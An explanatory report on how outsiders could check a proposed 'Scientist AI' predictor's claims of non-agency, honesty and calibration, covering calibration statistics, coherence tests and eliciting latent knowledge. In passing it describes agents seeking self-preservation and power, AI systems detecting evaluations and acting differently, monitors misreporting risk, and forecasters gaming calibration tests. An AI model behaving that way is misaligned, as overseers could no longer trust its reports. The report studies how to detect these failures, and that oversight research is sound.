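# Outside verification of a Scientist AI's claimed non-agency, honesty and calibration

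## What a Scientist AI is claimed to be, and what an outsider can see

Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that would estimate how probable statements are and would not try to bring anything about. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposed it with colleagues in 2025, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded that June, is developing it. It is expected to be safe because it would have no goals, whereas much other work on AI safety tries to give a capable system good goals or to contain one whose goals are in doubt. It would answer each question with an honest estimate of probability, and over many questions those estimates would match how often things turned out true.

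A single answer can't show whether a system is non-agentic, honest or calibrated. A disinterested predictor and a system tuned to reduce umbrella sales could both give a 0.05 probability of rain. The developer may also withhold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and its training records. Outsiders then have to find evidence by other means or take the developer's word.

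### From the 2025 proposal to LawZero

The case for a Scientist AI starts from a worry about agents, which are systems that act on the world in pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an innocent-looking goal can give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather power, because both help with almost any goal, and that nobody knows how to write down a goal without loopholes. The paper instead proposes a Scientist AI made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Its proposed uses are speeding up science, checking the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and helping researchers build even smarter systems safely.

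According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), a Scientist AI will first be used to check AI agents. This makes the question of trust more pressing, because people who rely on a monitor act on its estimates. A monitor that slightly underestimated the risk of certain actions would let them through.

The names of a Scientist AI's parts have changed. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), calls them the "estimator" and the "generator". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), calls them the Predictor and the Explainer, and this report uses those names. LawZero released that paper, the fullest account so far, on July 2, 2026. Its main result is a theorem on how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, given certain assumptions.

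### One question, three stages

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses a toy example to show most of how the system works. A user submits the statement that carrying out steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the system must return either a probability or nothing.

LawZero's approach to this question starts with the training data. Suppose that somebody once posted the recipe on a forum and wrote that it works. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including posts like this one. LawZero would first rewrite the post as a record that a certain user wrote these words on that forum on that date, which is true whether or not the recipe works. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and the rewriting contextualization. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements go into the dataset as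 facts. Whether the recipe works becomes a latent variable, which the data never state outright and the system must infer. Repeating a claim then has much less effect. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if people flooded the internet with "the Earth is flat", a system trained on contextualized text would mostly learn more about the people who write it.

The line between the two kinds of record is less settled than this suggests. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, although that sentence is not a measurement, a computation or a proof. Bengio and colleagues, however, treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. They also specify contextualization only as a set of requirements, with no finished algorithm. A person or program will have to sort every source in the training data, and the sorting will affect every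 answer the system gives.

Prediction is the second stage. The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number, Q(y | x). Training pushes that number towards a target that Bayes' rule defines. Write W for a hypothesis about how the world works, D_n for the fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 for the prior, the probabilities in force before any data come in. Then

P_n(W) = P_0(D_n | W) × P_0(W) / P_0(D_n).

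Conditioning on the recorded data D_n gives more weight to hypotheses that made the data likely and less weight to the others. It also gives a probability for any statement, P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n). This probability, the honest posterior, depends only on the prior and the data, so nobody's wishes about the answer affect it unless they influenced the choice of prior or data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours short descriptions of the world, and their analysis does not cover deliberately rigged datasets. Calculating P_n exactly is infeasible in practice, so a neural network has to approximate it.

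The Predictor can produce its number in one pass, or it can work through intermediate statements that the Explainer proposes. In the toxin case the Explainer might propose "the author of the post had carried out the recipe". The Predictor then estimates how likely that statement is, and how likely the toxin is if the statement is true and if it is false. With invented values of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.10, the average is

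0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55,

and 0.55 is the figure in LawZero's example. A real system would sample several such statements and average over them. It could also show them to the user, who would then have some reasoning to inspect along with the number.

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, handles the last stage. Before releasing the 0.55, it queries the same Predictor twice more, for the probability of an outcome the designers have marked as harmful if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail, the part of the scaffold that compares the two, withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by more than a threshold α. LawZero's example puts the risk after release at 30% and gives no figure for withholding the answer. If that figure were 1%, release would raise the odds of harm from 1/99 to 3/7, a factor of about 42,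 or 3.7 in natural log-odds. The user in the example receives "noprediction", while someone who asks whether it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030 gets 0.05.

The guardrail gets all its harm estimates from the Predictor whose answers it screens, so if those estimates were wrong, the guardrail would fail too. The whole safety case therefore depends on what people can establish about Q.

### Three claims, and where each one resides

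LawZero's main claims are that the Predictor is calibrated, honest and non-agentic. Calibration means that among the statements to which the Predictor gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Honesty means that its answers approximate the honest posterior and are not strategic. Non-agency means that it does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world.

Bengio and colleagues combine these claims when they define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". It is better to test the claims separately, because each can fail while another holds.

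Calibration is a relation between a system's answers and outcomes, so anyone can check part of it by recording the forecasts and waiting. Honesty depends on how the answers relate to what the system has inferred, which outcomes alone don't settle. As Bengio and colleagues accept, a Predictor with little data or a bad prior can be perfectly honest and still wrong. A system can also be well calibrated without being honest. If it always answered questions about rain with the long-run frequency for that date, it would be well calibrated even if it had inferred a much sharper forecast from the latest pressure charts and withheld it.

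Non-agency concerns what the outputs are selected for, in training and inside the network. It is the hardest of the three properties to picture because a good Predictor will constantly talk about agents. It has to forecast how a liar will lie and what people will do after reading its own answer. Bengio and colleagues regard all this as prediction, as long as none of it affects which number the Predictor reports. Their formal condition, consequence-invariance, prevents training from favouring a Predictor because of the effects of its answers.

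The claim is limited in two ways. First, Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants a system with plenty of intelligence but little of the other two. Second, the claim covers only the Predictor. The scaffold may search or use tools, and somebody could build an agent around a perfectly honest Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case does not by itself cover such larger systems, deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

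### What an outsider can examine

What outsiders can check depends first on which kind of access the developer gives them. Black-box access lets them send queries and read answers. White-box access lets them examine and run experiments on the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. Process access covers the training data, code, logs and decisions behind the model.

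White-box access and process access reveal different things, so these kinds of access can't simply be ranked from least to most. An outsider needs the records to tell whether the developer picked this version over another because its answers had worked out well in the world, and the weights to study what the network learned. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that researchers who want to assess safety claims need the data, code, saved checkpoints and training process as well as the outputs. Ai2 publishes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still strong for a Scientist AI, because consequence-invariance is partly a condition on training, and outputs alone don't show how the model was trained.

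Black-box access to a Scientist AI would also reveal less than the phrase suggests, because the scaffold receives each query and determines what to return. On the toxin question, the tester sees "noprediction" and learns neither the 55% nor the 30%. Bengio and colleagues worry about a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. A tester who never sees a harm estimate could look for this only by observing which answers the scaffold returns.

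Outside tests can refute the claim of honesty more easily than they can certify it. If testers showed that the Predictor's answers to one factual question shifted with who stood to gain from the answer, and could rule out innocent causes, they would seriously undermine the claim. Ten thousand clean answers would not establish it to the same degree, because the claim also covers questions that nobody asked. Clean answers are even weaker evidence if a system can tell a test from ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues themselves cite evidence that some current AI systems detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Calibration is a statistical claim, so a long enough record of forecasts can support it within a margin, for the kinds of question on the record. A single surprise refutes very little, since rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030 would be compatible with a forecast probability of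 0.05. A bad result also doesn't always point to a hidden goal, because too little computation or too little data can pull Q away from P_n.

Evidence about a Scientist AI may concern its design, its training run, or the copy that answers queries. The design is on paper, so a competent reader can check the proofs without access to the system. To know whether the developer followed the design, an outsider needs evidence that the training run used only contextualized data and that the developer did not use deployment results to choose between candidate models. An outsider also needs evidence that the server runs the model produced by that run, behind the guardrail and threshold the developer describes. A correct theorem offers no protection if the run broke its assumptions, and even a careful audit of the run provides little evidence about a copy that the developer later fine-tuned.

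### How much of it exists

As of late 2026, LawZero has described designs and work on components but has not publicly demonstrated a complete Scientist AI, so both closed and open versions remain hypothetical. According to the November article in Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales, and in July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating "core components". Some parts therefore presumably run inside LawZero. Outsiders can meanwhile test ordinary models for single properties that a Scientist AI should have. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this with current frontier language models that have had no Scientist AI training.

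The first demonstration may not match the published design. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that, at the launch, Bengio planned to start from open-source models, show that the method works and then seek funding to train at the scale of the leading systems. In the 2026 design, the Predictor is trained from scratch instead of being built on a pre-trained language model. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments with a converted language model could yield useful evidence of comparative advantages. But such a prototype would already have learned to imitate human text, something the design is meant to avoid, and its good behaviour would be weak evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold for a Predictor trained from scratch.

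Money is no longer the obvious obstacle. LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that it had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more, several times that amount. LawZero (2026) said that it would open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, and still described Scientist AI as "being developed". LawZero chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Government funding on this scale makes the developer's word a weaker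 substitute for outside checks, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

LawZero's closest thing to a release policy seems to be a remark by Fornasiere and colleagues that people could misuse the system and that access "will need to be restricted and regulated". Anyone with the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail and read the 55% that the scaffold withholds. The risk of theft is a second reason to keep few copies and guard them closely, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights or stop the thief from retraining them into an agent.

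Fornasiere and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about a public interface. They think it may be enough to let users query the system only in the register reserved for facts and to bar questions about the behaviour of agents. Barring those questions would considerably limit outside testers, who could otherwise use them to see how the Predictor models deception, including deception by an AI system.

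## Testing calibration and coherence through queries

Outsiders could test a Scientist AI's calibration by comparing a record of its forecasts with what happened, even if its interface accepted only plain factual questions. They could also test its coherence by asking several related questions on the same day and checking whether the answers are consistent. Researchers already run both tests on ordinary language models, and both require only black-box access.

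### What calibration leaves out

In symbols, calibration means that for every probability p a forecaster states,

Pr(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p,

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and nobody learns from her when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 0.6 on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 0.1 on the other 60, of which 6 do. She is calibrated too, and much more informative.

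Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of yes-or-no calls that are right. If the two had to call each day wet or dry, the first would always call it dry and be right on 70 days, while the second would be right on 78. Someone who made the same 78 correct calls but claimed 99% confidence in every call would be as accurate as the second but badly calibrated.

The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the average of (p − Y)² over all forecasts, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. To split the score into parts, sort the N forecasts into groups that share a stated probability p_k. If group k contains n_k forecasts and its events happened at rate o_k, while events overall happened at rate o, then

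Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, grows as the forecaster gets better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The last, uncertainty, depends only on the events. The table adds a forecaster who sorts the days as well as the second forecaster but exaggerates, saying 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.1.

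| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 or 0 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The exaggerator gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 0.3, so a good Brier score doesn't establish calibration. Testers should report the score's terms separately.

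The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. If it holds q and states p, its expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. But the tester doesn't know q, so a mediocre score could come from a forecaster that held something back or from one that knew no more. Comparison with a strong rival helps, though the differences are small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this split of the penalty to estimate that an agent could beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03.

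### How long the record has to be

Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.80 to many statements and only 75% of them turn out true. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing the gap, a tester needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 530

resolved questions, or about 420 if she tests only for overconfidence. All of them need a stated probability close to 0.80, so a check at ten levels of probability takes thousands. The formula also assumes that the questions resolve independently. If they come in clusters of ten, such as ten questions about one election, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to nearly 1,500.

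A guardrail depends most on small probabilities, which take more cases to check. Telling a true risk of 2% from a stated 1% takes about 1,000 cases with known outcomes, and telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 10,000. Few testers could observe the outcomes of that many dangerous situations, even if the scaffold released its harm estimates.

Testers should also keep the forecasts sealed until the events are over. A published forecast of a bank run can help cause one, and a forecaster whose predictions come true because they were published will look well calibrated.

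A tester can bound the AI's error rate by asking questions with known answers, where each response is either right or wrong. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no error in n answers would be 0.999^n, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. So 3,000 answers without an error let the tester conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. If one answer is wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 answers in total to reach the same conclusion.

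That bound holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and a dangerous system needn't err often. Suppose the Predictor answers 10,000 of a billion possible queries wrongly, and that these are the queries somebody needs for one harmful project. Each random probe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one. The chance that 10,000 probes hit at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%,

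and raising it to 95% takes about 300,000 probes. Even then, a hit would look like an ordinary mistake among thousands of good answers. The average would barely move: if each wrong answer earned the worst possible Brier penalty, all of them together would add 0.00001 to the score.

Testers who suspect a particular topic can find wrong answers with far fewer queries. If the same 10,000 wrong answers were all among a million queries about toxins, 300 random queries from that million would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the topic is hard to guess, and a guardrail may refuse to answer the very questions testers want to ask.

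Bengio and colleagues also make a claim about averages. They count a query as a failure of "epistemic caution" when the Predictor is confident and the honest posterior is not. At one of the levels they allow, the Predictor fails if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. They argue that such failures become vanishingly rare among the queries of actual use as training goes on, but accept that some may remain after any finite amount of training. They argue that the remaining errors are not dangerous because training is unlikely to coordinate them, which can't be tested with a random sample of answers.

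### Passing the test without knowing anything

A long, clean calibration record doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass a calibration test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) reviews this result and the ones that followed.

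The trick requires randomness. If an adversary controlled the weather and could foresee each forecast, it would send rain whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and sunshine otherwise, and the forecasts would soon be badly calibrated. A forecaster can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, because the adversary can't predict which side of 0.5 the forecast will fall on. The forecaster can also track which of its earlier forecasts were too high or too low, and choose each day's pair so that the errors cancel over time.

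Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that ends after a fixed number of days, uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter when both sides can randomize, so the forecaster has a random strategy that passes with the same high probability whatever nature does. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that removing the fixed end date doesn't prevent this, unless the test also uses forecasts that depend on data nobody has yet seen.

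*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) distinguishes between tests that use only the forecasts actually made and more general tests that also use what the forecaster would have predicted after histories that never happened. A public log of forecasts supports only the first kind. But a Scientist AI's Predictor returns Q(y | x) for any context x, so a tester with query access could ask for a forecast of Wednesday's weather after a wet Tuesday and after a dry one, and use both answers.

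Dekel and Feinberg proved in 2006 that a test with access to the forecaster's whole theory can resist manipulation. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomizes, the forecaster will fail the test on some sequences of outcomes. But their test needs infinite data. The 2013 paper finds a similar limit even when nature is much simpler, in that the order of the outcomes carries no information. A test can then separate informed from uninformed forecasters with infinite data, but not with any finite amount.

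The earlier theorems show that an ignorant forecaster has a winning strategy, but they don't account for how much computation it requires. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that runs quickly, but that an ignorant forecaster could reliably fool only by solving problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. This is somewhat reassuring, since any real Predictor has limited computing power, but ordinary calibration tests can still be fooled with little computation.

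Forecasters usually fool calibration tests by adjusting to their own past errors, which requires feedback. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as training on a fixed dataset and keeping no record of earlier queries, which would deny it that feedback. Testers can withhold feedback themselves by collecting all the forecasts before the first event resolves. They can also compare the forecaster with a well-informed rival, since an ignorant forecaster can't expect a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) develops another method from economics, which replaces the test with a contract that pays according to outcomes and checks whether the expert accepts it. This works only on an expert who wants to be paid, and a disinterested Predictor by definition does not.

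A knowledgeable forecaster can also exploit a calibration test, and a Scientist AI is more likely to know a great deal than to know nothing. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass by replacing truthful forecasts with less precise ones that are still right on average. Suppose a monitor blocks any action whose reported risk is above 35%. Half the actions carry a 10% risk and half carry a 50% risk. If the monitor reported 30% for every action, it would be perfectly calibrated but would let all the dangerous ones through. Its forecasts would have zero resolution, but a tester would recognize this as a problem only if she knew that better forecasts were possible.

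### Coherence: answers that have to fit together

Testers can check a system's coherence without waiting for outcomes. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. For example, a system might give 0.6 to A, 0.5 to B given A, and 0.45 to A and B together. The first two numbers imply 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the third, so the three probabilities are incoherent.

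Money is a natural measure of the size of the error. Each probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor sells one ticket on "A and B" for 0.45. She buys one ticket on B given A for 0.50, refunded if A doesn't happen, and half a ticket on A for 0.30.

| Outcome | Sold "A and B" | Bought "B given A" | Bought half of A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.55 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
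| A without B | +0.45 | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Not A | +0.45 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.15 |

She gains 0.15 per ticket sold on "A and B" whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a gain like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in the 1930s that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can build a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns this theorem into a test for language models. A computer searches for the best set of bets, which checks every implication of the probability rules for the chosen events at once.

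Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extending an earlier study of GPT-4. They had a language model combine questions from news articles and the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold into logically related sets. They then put each question to the forecaster separately and scored the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and another is the product rule that the example above breaks. They counted a violation when the answers allowed a guaranteed profit at least as large as that from giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, violated the negation rule on more than half the sets.

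These models are now old, but the study's link between coherence and accuracy still matters. Across forecasters, larger errors on the product rule went with worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. Errors on the negation rule were an unreliable guide, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the link exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate, and they tested only a limited selection of forecasters. Still, a tester with time for only a few rules should choose ones that involve conditional probabilities.

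Coherence is much easier to fake than knowledge. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies the negation rule and answers paraphrases identically, though it fails the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to satisfy particular rules, it improved on those rules, but its accuracy and its performance on other rules did not reliably improve. A Scientist AI's training is meant to penalize inconsistency directly, so good results on rules the developer trained on would be weak evidence of accuracy or of coherence on other rules. Outsiders should therefore choose their own rules and keep them private.

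*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes questions asked in independent sessions from questions asked within one chat, where a model can use its earlier answers to make later ones consistent. Independent sessions are generally the harder test, but they should be no harder for a Predictor without memory. The tester has to keep the context x the same throughout, since Q(y | x) may rightly change when x does.

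For a working system, Bengio and colleagues also suggest paraphrasing or translating questions, asking about contradictions and entailments, and comparing answers about "X is true" with answers about "someone claimed X". The last check would show whether contextualization had worked. A comparison with human errors might also show this. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that people judge an event likelier when somebody lists its parts, so that "death from heart disease, cancer or another illness" seems likelier than "death from illness". If a Scientist AI showed the same bias, that would be a hint, though far from proof, that it had learned to imitate human judgments.

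### How current models do

Results for ordinary language models show what the methods can detect and how large the errors now are.

Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on hard tests and considerably underconfident on easy ones. A test that mixed the two could show a small average gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that was badly calibrated on both, which is a good reason to report results by difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, several did worse than a calibrated random guesser, and two beat the human tester. More reasoning effort and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

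A model can also rank its chances of success sensibly while giving inaccurate probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability of success for each and then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it did not, it had given the settled one the higher probability about 71% of the time. Halving every probability would not change that figure, so it is evidence that the probabilities are informative but does not measure their calibration.

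*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on one narrow task, stated confidence failed even to rank answers for five of six frontier models. It was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The paper cites a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues that traces overconfidence to training methods that optimize a reward and finds better calibration where models learn to match data. If this holds up, it favours the Scientist AI design, which has no such reward. However, the evidence comes from existing language models, and the Predictor would learn from a different objective.

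Forecasts of real events are a harder test, because the answer can't have been in the training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Nel, in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration, and none beat the betting market. Records of this length reveal only large calibration errors. Even if all 104 forecasts had stated 80%, a tester could reliably have detected overconfidence only of about 12 percentage points or more.

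Coherence varies even more from model to model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and computed the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at each model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges of returns but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bettor could exploit this gap of 0.033 with three equal bets, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast better, but the differences in accuracy were small, with all Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

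Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make the answers ten times as incoherent. This would be a serious fault in a Scientist AI, because an irrelevant detail should not change the honest posterior. They caution that coherent beliefs can still be wrong. For example, someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

*Latent Coherence* comes closest to the Scientist AI design. It compares a model's direct answer with the one implied by its probabilities for the intermediate statements, which corresponds to comparing the Predictor's quick answer with its answer through the Explainer. In the toxin example, the intermediate statements implied a probability of 0.55. If the direct answer were 0.40, the gap would be 0.61 in log-odds. The best of the seven models had much smaller average gaps, 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and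 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, 0.37.

The gaps were close to zero on synthetic calculation questions that gave every number. They were much larger on verbal questions that linked several claims, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. The study asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from systematic inconsistency. Four of the seven models showed some systematic inconsistency, which averaging repeated answers would not remove. In DeepSeek V4-Pro, it appeared even on questions that gave every number. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

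The most useful result for testers is that incoherent answers also tended to be wrong. Within each model, direct answers with a large gap had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a small gap. Some of this is arithmetic, since two conflicting estimates can't both be right. Even so, an outsider could flag suspect answers without knowing the correct ones. The comparison used 95 questions per model, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

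### What a failed test would mean

An honest Predictor can fail a calibration test without answering strategically, because the posterior P_n that it matches can itself be wrong. Suppose all the records in D_n come from years when a drug cured 80% of infections, and a resistant strain then cuts the rate to 60%. A Predictor that matched P_n exactly would keep predicting 0.80, and about 36 cases would be enough to show that it was overconfident.

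Poor data cannot explain incoherence, because P_n is a single probability distribution and obeys the rules of probability however poor the data are. If the Predictor's answers contradict one another, at least one of them departs from the honest posterior. Coherence tests therefore test honesty more directly than calibration tests do. But limited computing power could produce contradictions as easily as a hidden purpose could, and Bengio and colleagues expect that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent, so the size and pattern of the contradictions matter more than their existence.

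LawZero's claims about accuracy are also hard to refute because they hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges on P_n over the queries of actual use, but they don't say how quickly, so no finite record can contradict them. This omission also matters for safety, because the guardrail can establish that a risk is below 10% under P_n only if the Predictor's answer is below 10% by more than the approximation error, and they leave measuring that error to future work. A developer could give outsiders a testable claim by publishing a figure in advance, such as a maximum calibration error for a named version on a named class of questions.

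## Testing whether the answers are honest

A Predictor could pass calibration and coherence tests and still report what people believe instead of what it has inferred. On most questions the two agree, because people are usually right about things they can check. To test honesty, an outsider has to find questions on which the two differ and know how an honest system would answer them.

### Truthfulness and two definitions of honesty

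A truthful answer is simply one that is true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it names the value that the system itself finds most probable. Write A for the system's own model of the world and o for what it has observed. The answer y to a question about Y is then honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o)

for every other value y′ that Y could take.

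The paper illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on his linesmen. Suppose the linesmen are right 99% of the time, but this time they wrongly report an offside and the referee follows them. He is honest but not truthful. Another referee believes that his linesmen take bribes and overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, though his error comes from a false belief about the linesmen rather than from bad information.

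Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system if its observations settle the question and its answers don't affect the world. This result helps little with a Scientist AI, which is mainly meant to give probabilities for questions the evidence leaves open.

LawZero's definition depends instead on whether the Predictor approximates P_n without strategy. The answers also differ in form. Friedl and colleagues consider systems that give a single best guess, such as "the sun is shining", and accept that their definition would have to change for a system that reports probabilities. The natural change is to call such a system honest if it states the probability it actually holds.

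The same answer can then be honest under one definition but not the other. Suppose P_n gives the toxin recipe a 0.55 chance of working, but limited computing power leaves the network with an internal estimate of 0.70. Reporting 0.70 would be honest about the network's belief but miss LawZero's target by 15 percentage points, while reporting 0.55 would hit the target but misstate the belief.

An outsider who sees only the reported number can't apply either definition directly. One requires knowing the system's beliefs, which even its developers may be unable to read (a later section covers attempts to find them in the activations). The other requires P_n, which nobody can feasibly compute in full.

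A tester does know the honest posterior for some questions. Bengio and colleagues note that P_n can be exactly 0 or 1 for proven theorems and for the outputs of programs, so a tester who runs a program knows the right probability for its output. She can also put all the relevant information into the context, x. If she writes in x that a coin's chance of heads was drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and that 7 of its first 10 tosses were heads, then the probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. A Predictor that answered 0.5 would have departed from the posterior, whatever the reason. But good answers about coins are only weak evidence that a Predictor will answer well when people are mistaken about a question or somebody has an interest in the answer.

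### Why correct feedback may not produce an honest system

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable system to report what it knows, including about things its trainers can't observe. For example, a system may learn to answer questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but never mention sunshine. Its trainers can check its answers about rainfall against the reports, but not its answers about sunshine.

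Friedl and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A system learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system can score perfectly in two ways, by working out whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. Nothing in the training data distinguishes them. They give different answers when somebody later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. A system that judges the code calls it incorrect, while a system that predicts the engineer, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, calls it correct.

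Their impossibility theorem generalizes the example. It has four premises:

- Training rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator's best guess is right in every situation that training covers.
- It is wrong in at least one situation that training doesn't cover.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

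Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a system that always pursues the second performs perfectly there, and a training method that is indifferent between the two may produce it. Outside training, that system repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

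The theorem shows that this kind of training may produce a simulator, but it doesn't give a probability. It would still hold if training produced a million honest systems for every simulator. It therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from this kind of training, but doesn't show that honesty is unlikely.

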